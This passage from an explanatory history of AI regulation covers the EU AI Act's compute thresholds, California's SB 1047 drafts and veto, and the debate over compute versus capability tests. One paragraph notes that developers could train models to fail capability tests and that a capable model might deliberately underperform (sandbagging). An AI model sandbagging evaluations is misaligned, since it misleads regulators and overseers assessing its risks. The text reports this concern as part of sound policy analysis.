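These duties resemble what safety-conscious developers had promised to do. Anthropic's levels got their force from specifying test results at which the company must adopt particular safeguards or pause training, but Article 55 specifies none. A provider whose model fails an evaluation must mitigate the risk, and the Act leaves it to a voluntary code of practice to suggest how. Crossing the compute threshold therefore triggers the duty to assess risk, but the Act has no higher tier.

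### How much came from developers' schemes

The compromise draft of December 2023 partly acknowledges its sources in one recital, which lists dangers that "international approaches" had identified. These include easier access to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and models that copy themselves or train other models. Weapons and self-copying models also appear in Anthropic's policy, but the recital does not name the approaches, and governments were discussing the same dangers that autumn. The recital also covers bias, disinformation and privacy, which Anthropic's levels do not cover.

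The compute threshold has a clearer history. Kutterer traces the idea to a group she calls the Center for AI Governance, and finds the precedent for an exact number in a July 2023 paper by Anderljung and colleagues, which gave 10^26 as an example. That paper predates Anthropic's policy, but some of its authors worked for developers. Developers' employees may therefore have influenced the Act through research, even if their companies' safety-level schemes did not.

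Negotiators had models for the two classes in EU law. The Digital Services Act sets basic duties for all online platforms and heavier ones for very large platforms. Kutterer sees the same structure in the AI Act, and compares the AI Act's right of rebuttal to one in the Digital Markets Act, under which large technology companies can contest their status as "gatekeepers". Open Future claimed that the Commission's two-tier suggestion resembled a policy paper it had published in July 2023. Open Future has an interest in claiming this, but if it is right, the idea was circulating in Brussels before Anthropic published its levels.

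Google's lobbying is the best evidence that a developer influenced the Act. Google wanted the Act to define its purpose in terms of capabilities and leave the details to codes, and the final law has both a capability standard and codes of practice. But Google lost on the compute threshold, and it had argued against multiple tiers, so it was not promoting a safety-level scheme.

This evidence suggests that Anthropic's policy had little direct influence on the Act. Both hold more capable models to stricter requirements, but the negotiators could have reached that principle from platform law and the research on compute. Developers' safety levels do not appear in the Act's text, and nobody involved appears to have credited them.

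### Counting compute

The Act requires providers to count compute but does not specify in detail what to include. Most of the method is in the Commission's guidelines of July 2025. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

The guidelines add a lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, to help decide whether a model is general-purpose. The Act's definition requires "significant generality" and competence at a wide range of tasks. The European Commission thought it could not list those tasks precisely, so it used compute as an "imperfect proxy". A model probably counts as general-purpose if its training compute exceeded the threshold and it can either produce text or speech or turn text prompts into images or video. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) records that the Commission had proposed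 10^22 in a draft. The Commission raised the number after deciding that its smallest example models, which universities and non-profits had trained for research, did not represent what the Act should cover.

The lower compute threshold, 10^23 operations, is easier to override with evidence of a model's actual capabilities than the upper one. A model trained with 10^24 operations only to transcribe speech exceeds the lower threshold, but the Commission does not treat it as a general-purpose AI model because it can do only one task. A broadly capable model meets the definition even if it was trained with fewer than 10^23 operations.

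Companies can estimate the total in two ways. One is the formula given earlier, 6 × parameters × tokens. The other uses the hardware:

training compute = N × L × H × U

The guidelines calculate training compute by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they run, the maximum number of operations each can perform per second, and the fraction of that maximum they achieve in practice. They give the example of a model that took 370,000 chip-hours on chips capable of 989 trillion operations per second. At half that speed, the total is about 6.5 × 10^23 operations. Reaching 10^25 would take about 5.6 million chip-hours, or 23 days with 10,000 chips.

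To determine whether a model falls in the strict class, a company must count the compute for every stage that improves the model, including later fine-tuning. If it generates 100 artificial training examples and keeps the best 10, it must count the compute for all 100, unless it makes the data publicly accessible. It does not have to count safety tests, failed experiments or training a separate model to grade the main model's answers. The estimate is allowed to be off by up to 30%, so a company could report 8 × 10^24 in good faith when the true figure was slightly above the threshold.

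The most important exclusion concerns distillation, in which a developer trains a new model to imitate an existing "parent" model. Under the guidelines, the developer counts the compute used to generate non-public training data with the parent, but not the compute used to build the parent. A distilled model may therefore inherit abilities that took far more than 10^25 operations to create and still fall below the threshold. Google pointed out this weakness in 2023, and the Commission's main remedy is designation.

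### When a modified model becomes somebody else's

Many companies take a finished model and train it further. The Commission did not want each of them to become a provider with its own duties, so it set a rough test. A company becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the cutoff is a third of the relevant threshold instead. That is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24, for a model in the systemic-risk class, and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models.

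Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, so under this test another company would become a provider if it modified the model using more than about 1.26 × 10^25 further operations. Because the parameter count stays at 405 billion, this is equivalent to training on more than 5.2 trillion tokens, a third of the 15.6 trillion Meta used. The last column of the table covers a hypothetical model that is otherwise identical but whose developer kept its training figures secret.

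| Tokens used in the modification | Compute (FLOP) | Share of the original | New provider? | If the original compute were unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 2.4 × 10^23 | 0.6% | No | No |
| 2 trillion | 4.9 × 10^24 | 13% | No | Yes |
| 6 trillion | 1.5 × 10^25 | 38% | Yes | Yes |

In the middle row, the same work makes the company a provider only if the original developer did not disclose the model's training compute. In that case, the company would reach the limit at about 1.4 trillion tokens. The substitute test is therefore stricter for very large models.

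If the original model is in the systemic-risk class, the law presumes that the modified model is too. The company that modified it must then notify the Commission and take on the Article 55 duties. For other models, the company only has duties related to the modification, such as documenting the new training data.

The European Commission expected few modifications to pass the test in 2025. It reasoned that an original provider cannot foresee how such extensive training will change the risks, which implies that the original provider should account for smaller changes in its own assessment. That is difficult when anyone can download the model. A company that trained Llama on 100 billion tokens of virology papers would use well under 1% of the original compute, so it would not meet the test for becoming a provider, even if the modified model was much more useful for making a weapon. The test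 is only indicative, so the Commission could still argue that the change in risk was significant, but it would first have to learn of the modification.

### Enforcement by December 2026

The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models, require safeguards, order a model's withdrawal from the market and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025, including Llama 3.1 405B, have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

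The Commission has few people for this work. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people just before its new powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). By October it also had the advice of a scientific panel of 60 experts, according to the news site Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information in late August. A request does not imply that a company has broken the law. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. Mondaq describes two sets of requests. The first covered safety, security and independent evaluation, and reportedly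 went to companies that included developers of some of the most advanced models. The second went to more than 30 companies and covered copyright and missing summaries of training data. The duties on copyright and summaries apply to every provider of a general-purpose model, regardless of the model's capabilities. Arab 48 instead gives the figure of 30 for the safety requests.

In July 2026 an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the Act's rules on high-risk uses to December 2027 and August 2028. The duties for general-purpose models were already in force, and the power to fine their providers began in August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The official amended text, the European Commission's *Article 51*, still sets the compute presumption at 10^25 floating-point operations.

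By December 2026, the Commission appears to have designated no model under Annex XIII and accepted no rebuttal, though it could have accepted one without publicity because it must protect companies' confidential information. If it has done neither, the provisions that let capability override the compute count have not yet changed any model's class.

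## California's SB 1047, 2024: from comparable performance to training cost

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in California on 7 February 2024, about three months after President Biden signed his executive order. The bill would have required developers of the largest AI models to write safety plans, test their models and withhold any that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. Legislators had amended it ten times by late August, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the final version on 29 September.

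Wiener's bill at first also covered models likely to perform as well as those above the compute threshold. By June he had dropped that provision, and the bill covered only models that were above the threshold and expensive to train.

### Comparable performance

As introduced, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) applied to "covered models". These included models trained with more than 10^26 operations "in 2024", and any model that "could reasonably be expected to have similar performance" on common benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. They also included models that fell short on a specific benchmark but were "of otherwise similar general capability".

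Wiener soon reworded this. In the version of 16 April, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a covered model is one trained with

- more than 10^26 operations; or
- enough compute that it "could reasonably be expected to have similar or greater performance" than a model above that threshold in 2024, on benchmarks of general performance.

The second criterion fixed a level of performance and let compute vary. Suppose better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 2.8 a year, the estimate Anthropic used in its policy. A developer could then match a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations using about 3.6 × 10^25 in 2025 and 1.3 × 10^25 in 2026, so the bill would have covered more models each year without amendment. Under the EU's AI Act, by contrast, the capability standard rises with the best models, so a model that once met it can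 later fall short.

Wiener explained the threshold in a statement included in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a staff analysis for a hearing on 2 April. Developers had probably used only about 10^25 operations to train the largest models so far. Tests of those models had found warning signs but no hazardous abilities, so he thought it prudent to test anything substantially larger. He conceded that compute predicts average performance better than performance on any one task. The threshold therefore determined which models developers had to test, much as effective compute did in Anthropic's RSP. The committee's staff noted that Biden's order used the same number.

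A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce objected that the thresholds would be obsolete within a year. It also argued that a model's size does not determine its risk, so the definition would burden large models developed responsibly and miss small ones developed with malicious intent. The committee's staff complained about a lack of clarity and asked who would decide which benchmarks were "commonly used". Wiener promised to work on an answer.

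### Capability as a way out

In the early versions, a developer could escape most of the duties by showing that a covered model lacked any "hazardous capability". The term meant the ability to enable certain harms that would be much harder to cause without such a model. Those harms were

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
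- at least $500 million of damage from a model acting on its own in ways that would be criminal for a person; and
- other threats of comparable severity.

An ability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had trained the model further to bring it out.

The February text required every developer to decide, before training, whether it could make a "positive safety determination". To make one, it had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to one, allowing a margin for safety and for later modifications. In April Wiener made the determination optional and renamed it the "limited duty exemption". One way to qualify was to show that the model would perform worse on all relevant benchmarks than either another exempt model or a model that the bill did not cover and that plainly lacked hazardous capabilities. Anderljung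 and colleagues had suggested a similar exemption in July 2023.

At this stage the bill resembled a safety-level scheme with a single step. A model's training compute determined whether the bill covered it, and its capability determined whether the heavier duties applied. Like Anthropic's own rules, the bill put the burden of proof on the developer. In 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed a weapons threshold, so it had to apply the stronger safeguards. A Californian developer in the same position would have had to meet the bill's full set of duties.

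The Chamber of Commerce called the exemption a catch-22, because a developer could not test a model before training it but could not train it before making the determination. The Senate committee's staff replied that this misread the bill. A developer had only to determine *whether* it could rule out hazardous capabilities. If it could not, as the staff expected of most developers, it could still train the model with safeguards in place. The staff were right about the text, but their answer implied that the exemption would seldom help anyone before training. A developer could try again to qualify by testing the finished model.

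The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), written for a hearing on 18 June, argued for ending the exemption. It said that asking for an assessment of a model "before it exists" was confusing. More fundamentally, it said the bill rested on the idea that advanced models are inherently risky above a certain compute threshold, so exempting some of them altogether made little sense. At the hearing, which CalMatters transcribed, Wiener accepted the committee's amendments and named the removal of the exemption first.

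The same amendments removed the term "hazardous capability". The staff pointed out that the bill defined both this term and "critical harm" by reference to the same list, so the amendments reworded the bill in terms of the risk of causing or enabling a critical harm. Developers still had to assess what their models could do, but a good result no longer reduced their duties.

### The cost condition

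The $100 million figure was at first a description of training costs, not a legal requirement. When Wiener introduced the bill, Akin Gump's *California Introduces Senate Bill 1047* (2024) explained that training a model above the compute threshold would cost more than that. Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, gave the same figure in the spring.

Training cost had become a criterion by 5 June, in the first version after the Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1. That version also dropped the comparable-performance criterion. Foley & Lardner (2024) quote the 3 July version, which defined a covered model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, "the cost of which exceeds one hundred million dollars". Developers were to calculate the cost from average market prices for cloud computing at the start of training.

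| Version | Models covered | Fine-tuning that makes a copy a new model | Exemption for models without dangerous abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 February | Over 10^26 FLOP in 2024, or similar performance or general capability | None | Yes |
| 16 April | Over 10^26 FLOP, or enough compute to expect the performance of such a model in 2024 | None | Yes |
| 5 June | Over 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million | Over 25% of the original model's compute | Yes |
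| 20 June | Over 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million | At least 3 × 10^25 FLOP | No |
| Late August | Over 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million | At least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and over $10 million | No |

Critics pressured Wiener, saying that the bill would hurt start-ups and open-source developers. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, traces the Assembly's amendments to stakeholders who argued that the bill would stifle innovation. Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog, read the cost condition as a way to exclude models developed by small companies. Wiener said, in remarks quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory, that he was aiming at "incredibly large and powerful models" that, as far as anyone knew, did not yet exist. A threshold in dollars makes it easier for a start-up to believe that the bill is aimed at such models than a threshold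 of 10^26 operations does.

*Legal Considerations* points out that the two definitions guard against opposite errors. A model needed to meet only one of the April criteria, so the performance criterion extended the law to capable models trained with little compute. The June definition required a model to meet both conditions, so the cost condition exempted large models that had become cheap to train.

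The chip in the European Commission's example from the previous section, running at half its maximum speed, performs about 1.8 × 10^18 operations an hour. A training run of 10^26 operations therefore takes about 56 million chip-hours, and it costs more than $100 million only if each hour costs more than about $1.80. At $1 an hour, a developer could use nearly 1.8 × 10^26 operations before the law applied. The new condition probably excluded no models in 2024, but it would have excluded more as computing became cheaper.

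The Assembly committee's staff knew that 10^26 operations might be the wrong threshold. They thought that a model trained with 10^25 operations might one day be able to cause a critical harm, or that models trained with 10^26 might prove harmless and overwhelm the regulator with paperwork. Their amendments therefore let a new state body change the compute thresholds starting in 2027. By the end of August, the bill gave this power to the Government Operations Agency. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* explains that the agency could not change the dollar amounts.

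Because of that restriction, the agency could in practice have made the law cover fewer models, but hardly more. At $1.80 an hour, training a model with 10^25 operations costs about $10 million. Even if the agency had lowered the compute threshold to 10^25, the model would still have been exempt because it fell below the cost threshold. The staff acknowledged a version of this problem and said that the legislature might have to change the cost threshold itself.

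### Fine-tuned models

The bill also needed a rule for when a company that fine-tuned someone else's model (trained it further on new data) became responsible for the resulting model.

In the early drafts, a modified copy remained a "derivative model" however much anyone changed it, and most duties fell on the original developer. The June drafts set a limit on fine-tuning compute, first at a quarter of the original compute and then at 3 × 10^25 operations. A company that fine-tuned a covered model beyond the limit legally became its developer.

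The Assembly committee's staff doubted that this division could work. They cited leaked, possibly unreliable figures that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens. They also cited OpenAI's guidance that fine-tuning begins to change a model's behaviour after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, which is about one 65-millionth of the GPT-4 figure. The original developer would have to guarantee the model's safety against any fine-tuning from that minimum up to nearly a third of the original training, and the staff wrote that it was "not clear that this is possible". They kept the limit anyway and left the regulator to revise it as evidence accumulated.

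In August legislators added a requirement that the fine-tuning also cost more than $10 million. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, described this as more protection for open-source models. The requirement would have made no difference at first, because fine-tuning at the limit of 3 × 10^25 operations already cost about $30 million, at $1.80 an hour for computing. It would have mattered if computing had become much cheaper or the agency had lowered the limit on operations.

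### The safety and security protocol

Before training a covered model, a developer had to adopt a written "safety and security protocol". Under the June amendments this document had to

- give reasonable assurance that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm;
- state its requirements objectively enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed them;
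- identify the tests that would show the risk to be acceptable, in enough detail for others to repeat them;
- explain how the tests allowed for later modifications of the model; and
- describe when the developer would shut the model down, and how it could change the protocol.

The developer also had to put senior staff in charge, review the protocol every year and protect the model against theft, including by "advanced persistent threats" (skilled, well-resourced hackers such as those working for states).

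Much of this is in the RSP, which also required tests, protection of model weights and a senior official to oversee the policy. Anthropic tested versions of its models without safeguards and, in 2023, kept a margin between its tests and the point of danger. But the bill had no levels. Every covered model needed a protocol that met the same legal standard, and a developer did not have to state in advance which safeguards each test result would require. Some duties went further than the RSP, such as the ability to shut down every copy under the developer's control. The harms in the bill were far smaller than Anthropic's "catastrophe".

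In April, Wiener told the Senate committee that the duties were "modeled on responsible best practices pioneered by leading developers", but he did not name any developer. The committee's staff pointed to voluntary promises that seven companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had made at the White House in July 2023, before the RSP existed. Another sponsor, the Center for AI Safety, quoted METR, the non-profit whose framework Anthropic had credited for the RSP. Wiener thus acknowledged borrowing from the industry, and Anthropic's policy was very likely part of what he had in mind, but the evidence does not show that he meant it in particular.

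The early drafts would also have let developers' practices keep changing what the law required. Developers would have had to implement "covered guidance", which included relevant safety practices and testing procedures used by developers of comparable models. If a stricter test adopted by Anthropic had come to count as industry best practice, its competitors might have had to adopt it too. Industry groups complained that nobody could tell what counted as best practice. The June amendments removed this duty and required developers only to consider guidance from the government and reputable standards bodies.

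### The duty not to release

Under the February text, developers had to "refrain from" training or releasing a covered model while an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. This was the closest the bill came to Anthropic's commitment to pause. The Assembly committee's staff looked up "refrain" in a dictionary and worried that the word required developers only to try not to release a dangerous model. They replaced it with "shall not", which barred developers from using a covered model commercially or making it available to the public if there was an unreasonable risk.

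The June amendments therefore strengthened the ban on release but replaced the ban on training with a requirement that developers take reasonable measures to prevent their models from posing such risks. Anthropic's promise covered both training and release, because a thief can steal a dangerous model that its developer has never released.

The standards also differed. Anthropic compared test results with thresholds that it had chosen and could revise. Under SB 1047, a court would have decided what risk was unreasonable, so developers would have been less certain of the limit and unable to change it themselves. A later version of the RSP also allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor acted recklessly, which the bill would not have permitted.

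### Anthropic and OpenAI respond

In July 2024 Anthropic told the legislature in a letter that it would support the bill with amendments. It proposed that companies write their own safety protocols and that courts consider the quality of a protocol if a catastrophe followed. It did not want the state to prescribe safety measures and punish companies before any harm had occurred, because developers were still learning which measures worked.

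Legislators accepted much of this. *Guide to SB 1047*, a close reading of the August text by Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who favoured the bill, credits Anthropic with many of the last amendments. The bill now required developers to take "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence cases, instead of giving "reasonable assurance" of safety. To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, courts would weigh the quality of its protocol and whether the developer had followed it. The state could seek financial penalties only after actual harm or an imminent risk, though it could still ask a court to order compliance. Legislators also abolished the planned Frontier Model Division, which would have supervised developers, and dropped the threat of perjury charges over false safety certificates. In return, developers would have to publish their protocols, with sensitive parts removed.

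On 21 August Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Newsom that the revised bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though he was not certain. He compared the protocols it required to the policies that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had already adopted. Other companies had no such policy or only a vague one, he wrote, and nothing stopped a developer from misleading the public about its policy or its test results. He therefore thought it useful to require every large developer to have a protocol and be honest about it, even if the company chose the details.

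This is the clearest statement by a developer that the protocol resembled its own scheme. It is less useful as evidence of what the first draft borrowed, because Anthropic had by then helped to reshape the bill. Anthropic's influence is easiest to see in the August amendments, which moved the bill towards letting companies set their own rules.

OpenAI opposed the bill that month, although it had published its own safety-level scheme, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. It argued that Congress should make rules for AI risks that affect national security, and that a state law would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Wiener answered that OpenAI had not criticised any specific provision, and that his bill asked large developers to do what they had already committed to doing. He did not mention that a company can rewrite a voluntary policy when it becomes inconvenient,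 whereas the bill would have let the state's attorney general go to court.

### Newsom's veto

In his veto message, Newsom asked whether the state should regulate models based on their cost and the number of computations needed to develop them, or evaluate a system's actual risks regardless of these factors. He argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models might give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data.

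Newsom was right that SB 1047 left a gap for small, specialized models. Biden's order had a separate, much lower threshold for models trained on biological data, but SB 1047 did not. The comparable-performance criterion would not have filled the gap either, because a model that can only design proteins scores badly on tests of general ability. The criterion would instead have covered small models that matched the general ability of the largest 2024 models at a fraction of the cost.

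But dangerous small models are a reason to cover more models, and the veto left the state covering none. Supporters of the bill replied that Newsom had offered no workable test to replace compute and cost. The bill's history supports them, since Senate staff had found the benchmark criterion unclear and Assembly staff had rejected an exemption that depended on predicting a model's abilities before training. Newsom suggested looking at the setting in which a system is used, which makes sense for software that screens job applicants but is much less useful against someone who asks a general chatbot for help with a virus.

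That reply does not show that a training cost of $100 million is a good measure of danger, and Newsom could have asked for a separate biological threshold like the one in Biden's order. Instead, he convened a group of experts, and Wiener drew on their report for his next bill, SB 53, in 2025.

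## The debate over compute, capability and company size, 2024–2025

While California's legislators were amending SB 1047, researchers were debating whether a law should choose which AI models to regulate by how much computation was used to train them, a question Newsom later raised in his veto message. Hardly anyone in the debate thought training compute was a good measure of danger. Its defenders said no better measure was available early and cheaply enough, while its critics said it was getting worse every year. In July 2025, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposed regulating companies instead, based on how much they spend on AI.

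Governments had shown some interest in capability. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to define thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable, and 27 countries and the EU said they would work on such thresholds too (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). But a survey of the field that year in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) found three developers using capability thresholds to decide on safeguards and no regulators doing so.

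### Compute as a first filter

The fullest defence of using compute is *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), which accepts most of the criticism. Compute predicts a model's loss, which is its average error on the text it learns to predict. Loss roughly predicts what the model can do, which in turn roughly predicts how dangerous it is. Because each of these relationships is imprecise, Heim and Koessler call compute "a very crude proxy" for risk and would use it only to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Tests of those models would then determine the safeguards.

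This reflects a general rule that the cruder a measure is, the less burdensome and more reversible the duties it triggers should be. On this view, crossing a compute threshold can justify making a company notify a regulator, test its model and guard the weights during training, provided it can relax the precautions if the model turns out to be harmless, but it can't justify keeping the model off the market. Heim and Koessler point to laws that already work this way. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks they create, and the US Environmental Protection Agency checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before it carries out a full ecological assessment.

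Koessler and colleagues would ideally set limits on risk itself, meaning the probability of a harm of a given severity. US aviation guidance, for example, says that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. They think governments are the most legitimate bodies to set such limits for AI, but nobody can estimate AI risks reliably enough to enforce one. They therefore suggest that a developer choose a tolerable level of risk, work out which abilities would take a model past it, and adopt those abilities as its capability thresholds, without reference to compute.

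### The case against capability as a coverage test

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) agrees that a law covering every model with a dangerous ability would be more direct than one using compute, but observes that people often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained or even released it. By then a thief may have copied the weights. Researchers have tried to forecast abilities before training, but according to Heim and Koessler the forecasters disagree so much that their forecasts are probably unreliable. Compute is known in advance, and a cloud provider can check the total without seeing the developer's data or code.

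The timing argument is strong for duties that begin before or during training, such as protecting the weights. It is weaker for duties that begin at release, because by then the developer has a finished model to test. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* acknowledges that a legislature wanting only to control releases could use a capability test. SB 1047 and the EU's AI Act both included duties that began before release.

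Companies also need to know whether a law applies to them. *Legal Considerations* warns that uncertainty leads some firms to spend money complying with rules that don't cover them and others to break rules they thought they could ignore. American courts can also strike down a law that punishes people without fair notice of what it requires, and a numerical threshold protects well against that challenge. The threshold is even more useful to small firms. Heim and Koessler estimated that the computing for a 10^26-operation training run cost about $70 million, on an optimistic assumption about prices. A start-up with $5 million to spend could be sure it was exempt without asking a lawyer.

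A capability threshold would not give the start-up the same assurance, because the company would have to show that its model can't do something, which is especially hard for evaluators. A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability or because the tester asked in the wrong way, since small changes in wording can produce very different answers. Researchers also disagree about which tests are adequate, even for ordinary skills such as mathematics. Anthropic could not rule out the relevant capabilities in Claude Opus 4, so a company of ten people would be unlikely to do so for its own model.

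Test results are also easier to manipulate than compute. A developer that wants to stay outside a law can choose easy tests or train its model to do badly on them. Researchers also worry that a sufficiently capable model might deliberately underperform, which they call sandbagging. With the same data, a developer that cuts compute usually gets a worse model unless it finds a more efficient method.

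In a related argument, Ball and Ramakrishnan say that if discovering a dangerous ability brings a company under a law, the company does better not to look for one. The public depends heavily on developers for information about what their models can do, so this incentive would suppress the evidence that regulation is supposed to produce. The argument applies mainly to deciding which companies a law covers. Once a law covers a company for another reason and requires it to test, failing to look becomes a breach. The company might still test half-heartedly to avoid an escalation trigger, but a regulator could at least inspect its methods.

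In 2024 governments were also poorly placed to run tests themselves. Heim and Koessler thought that regulators might lack the expertise, that there was no mature industry of outside testers, and that the field was very new, with the first paper on evaluating dangerous abilities published only about a year earlier. This objection is the least permanent because governments can hire people, though progress has been slow. The EU's small evaluation unit may be able to examine the leading models, but not to decide borderline cases for every company that asks.

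Heim and Koessler advise regulators against adopting effective compute, the adjusted measure that Anthropic used to schedule its assessments. Researchers haven't agreed on which performance test to base it on or when to apply the test, and an outsider would need confidential information to check the result. Heim and Koessler think the measure is better suited to a company comparing its own models.

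### Keeping a number up to date

A fixed threshold also goes out of date. *Legal Considerations* gives the example of US export controls in the 1990s, which defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform each second. The Clinton administration had to raise the limit repeatedly as ordinary computers reached it. These updates worked until the unit itself stopped being useful, and for several years the controls were "ineffective at best".

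An agency can usually change a number faster than a legislature can, but a US federal agency normally has to publish a proposal, take comments and answer them, which takes from several months to several years. White House review can add several more months. In June 2024 the Supreme Court ended the rule that courts must defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous federal law. *Legal Considerations* discusses a hypothetical federal law with SB 1047's early comparable-performance criterion. An agency that published a new compute figure each year to match that standard might lose in court if the law didn't clearly authorise it to set one. Even with that authority, the agency might have no power to replace compute with another measure. The Supreme Court's ruling concerns federal agencies, so it would not have bound California's courts in interpreting SB 1047.

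It isn't obvious whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time, and Heim and Koessler give reasons for each. A threshold meant to cover models with certain abilities should fall as algorithms improve, as Altman had told the Senate. But the same progress brings those abilities within reach of universities and start-ups, and a lower threshold would put the burden of compliance on them. Cheaper chips add to that burden without making a model trained with 10^26 operations more dangerous. Computing per dollar on machine-learning chips had been doubling about every 2.1 years.

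Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, proposes a threshold that adjusts automatically by covering a fixed percentile of each year's new models, ranked on an index of several measures. *Legal Considerations* discusses an approach from chemicals regulation. US law requires a licence to make any chemical that is not on an official list of known substances. An AI law could similarly cover models that regulators do not yet understand and stop covering each one once they do. This fits the idea of a "frontier" well, but someone still has to decide which new models are unfamiliar enough to count, and the obvious way to do that in advance is by compute.

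### How well compute tracks capability

Hooker argues more broadly that the link between compute and risk was already breaking down. She led the research arm of Cohere, which develops AI models for businesses. Cohere had an interest in the debate, and its *The Limits of Thresholds* presented the evidence against compute thresholds to policymakers. Hooker also claims that schemes like Anthropic's equate compute with danger, but this is wrong about Anthropic's RSP, whose safeguards depended on test results. Most of her evidence about models, however, is public and easy to check.

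Her most striking examples are small models that beat large ones. Meta's Llama 3 8B easily outperformed Falcon 180B, a model from Abu Dhabi with more than 22 times as many parameters. However, legal thresholds are set in training operations, and Meta trained its model on far more text, about 15 trillion tokens against 3.5 trillion. By the usual formula, Llama took about 7.2 × 10^23 operations and Falcon about 3.8 × 10^24, roughly five times as many. Llama still won with much less compute, but comparing parameters greatly exaggerates the gap in compute. Both models were well below every general threshold then in law, so a regulator using compute as a filter would have treated them alike.

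Hooker's complaint about prediction is harder to answer. Compute is a poor guide to particular abilities, as Anderljung and colleagues had already conceded, so a legislator has no scientific basis for choosing 10^26 over a somewhat higher or lower number. Heim and Koessler reply that she overlooks the thresholds' purpose as a filter, which needs only to catch most of the worrying models without catching too many others. Their reply is fair as long as compute still separates the two groups, which depends on how quickly methods improve.

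If better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of three each year, they would cut it by a factor of 27 over three years. Performance that took 10^26 operations in 2023 would then take about 3.7 × 10^24 in 2026, well below even the EU's threshold.

The threefold annual gain in algorithmic efficiency is a round figure. Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. In January 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic guessed that the gain had reached about fourfold a year. Over three years, a threefold annual gain would cut the compute needed by a factor of 27, and a fourfold gain would cut it by a factor of 64.

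| Estimate | Yearly gain | Operations needed in 2026 to match 10^26 in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, slow end | 1.8 times | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| Ho and colleagues, central | 2.8 times | 4.4 × 10^24 |
| Amodei | 4 times | 1.6 × 10^24 |
| Ho and colleagues, fast end | 5.3 times | 6.8 × 10^23 |

The slow and fast ends of the range are 25 times apart after three years, and the EU's threshold of 10^25 lies between them. An agency trying to hold a threshold at a constant level of ability would be guessing. More recent work casts doubt on using a single yearly factor at all. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) tested many of the innovations separately and found that most of the gain came from changes that help large models much more than small ones, above all the move to the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. If this is right,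 small developers have gained less from better algorithms than the averages suggest, and a low fixed threshold goes out of date more slowly than a high one.

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, which uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. DeepSeek reported that the model beat Llama 3.1 405B on most tests, although Meta had used more than 11 times as much compute to train Llama.

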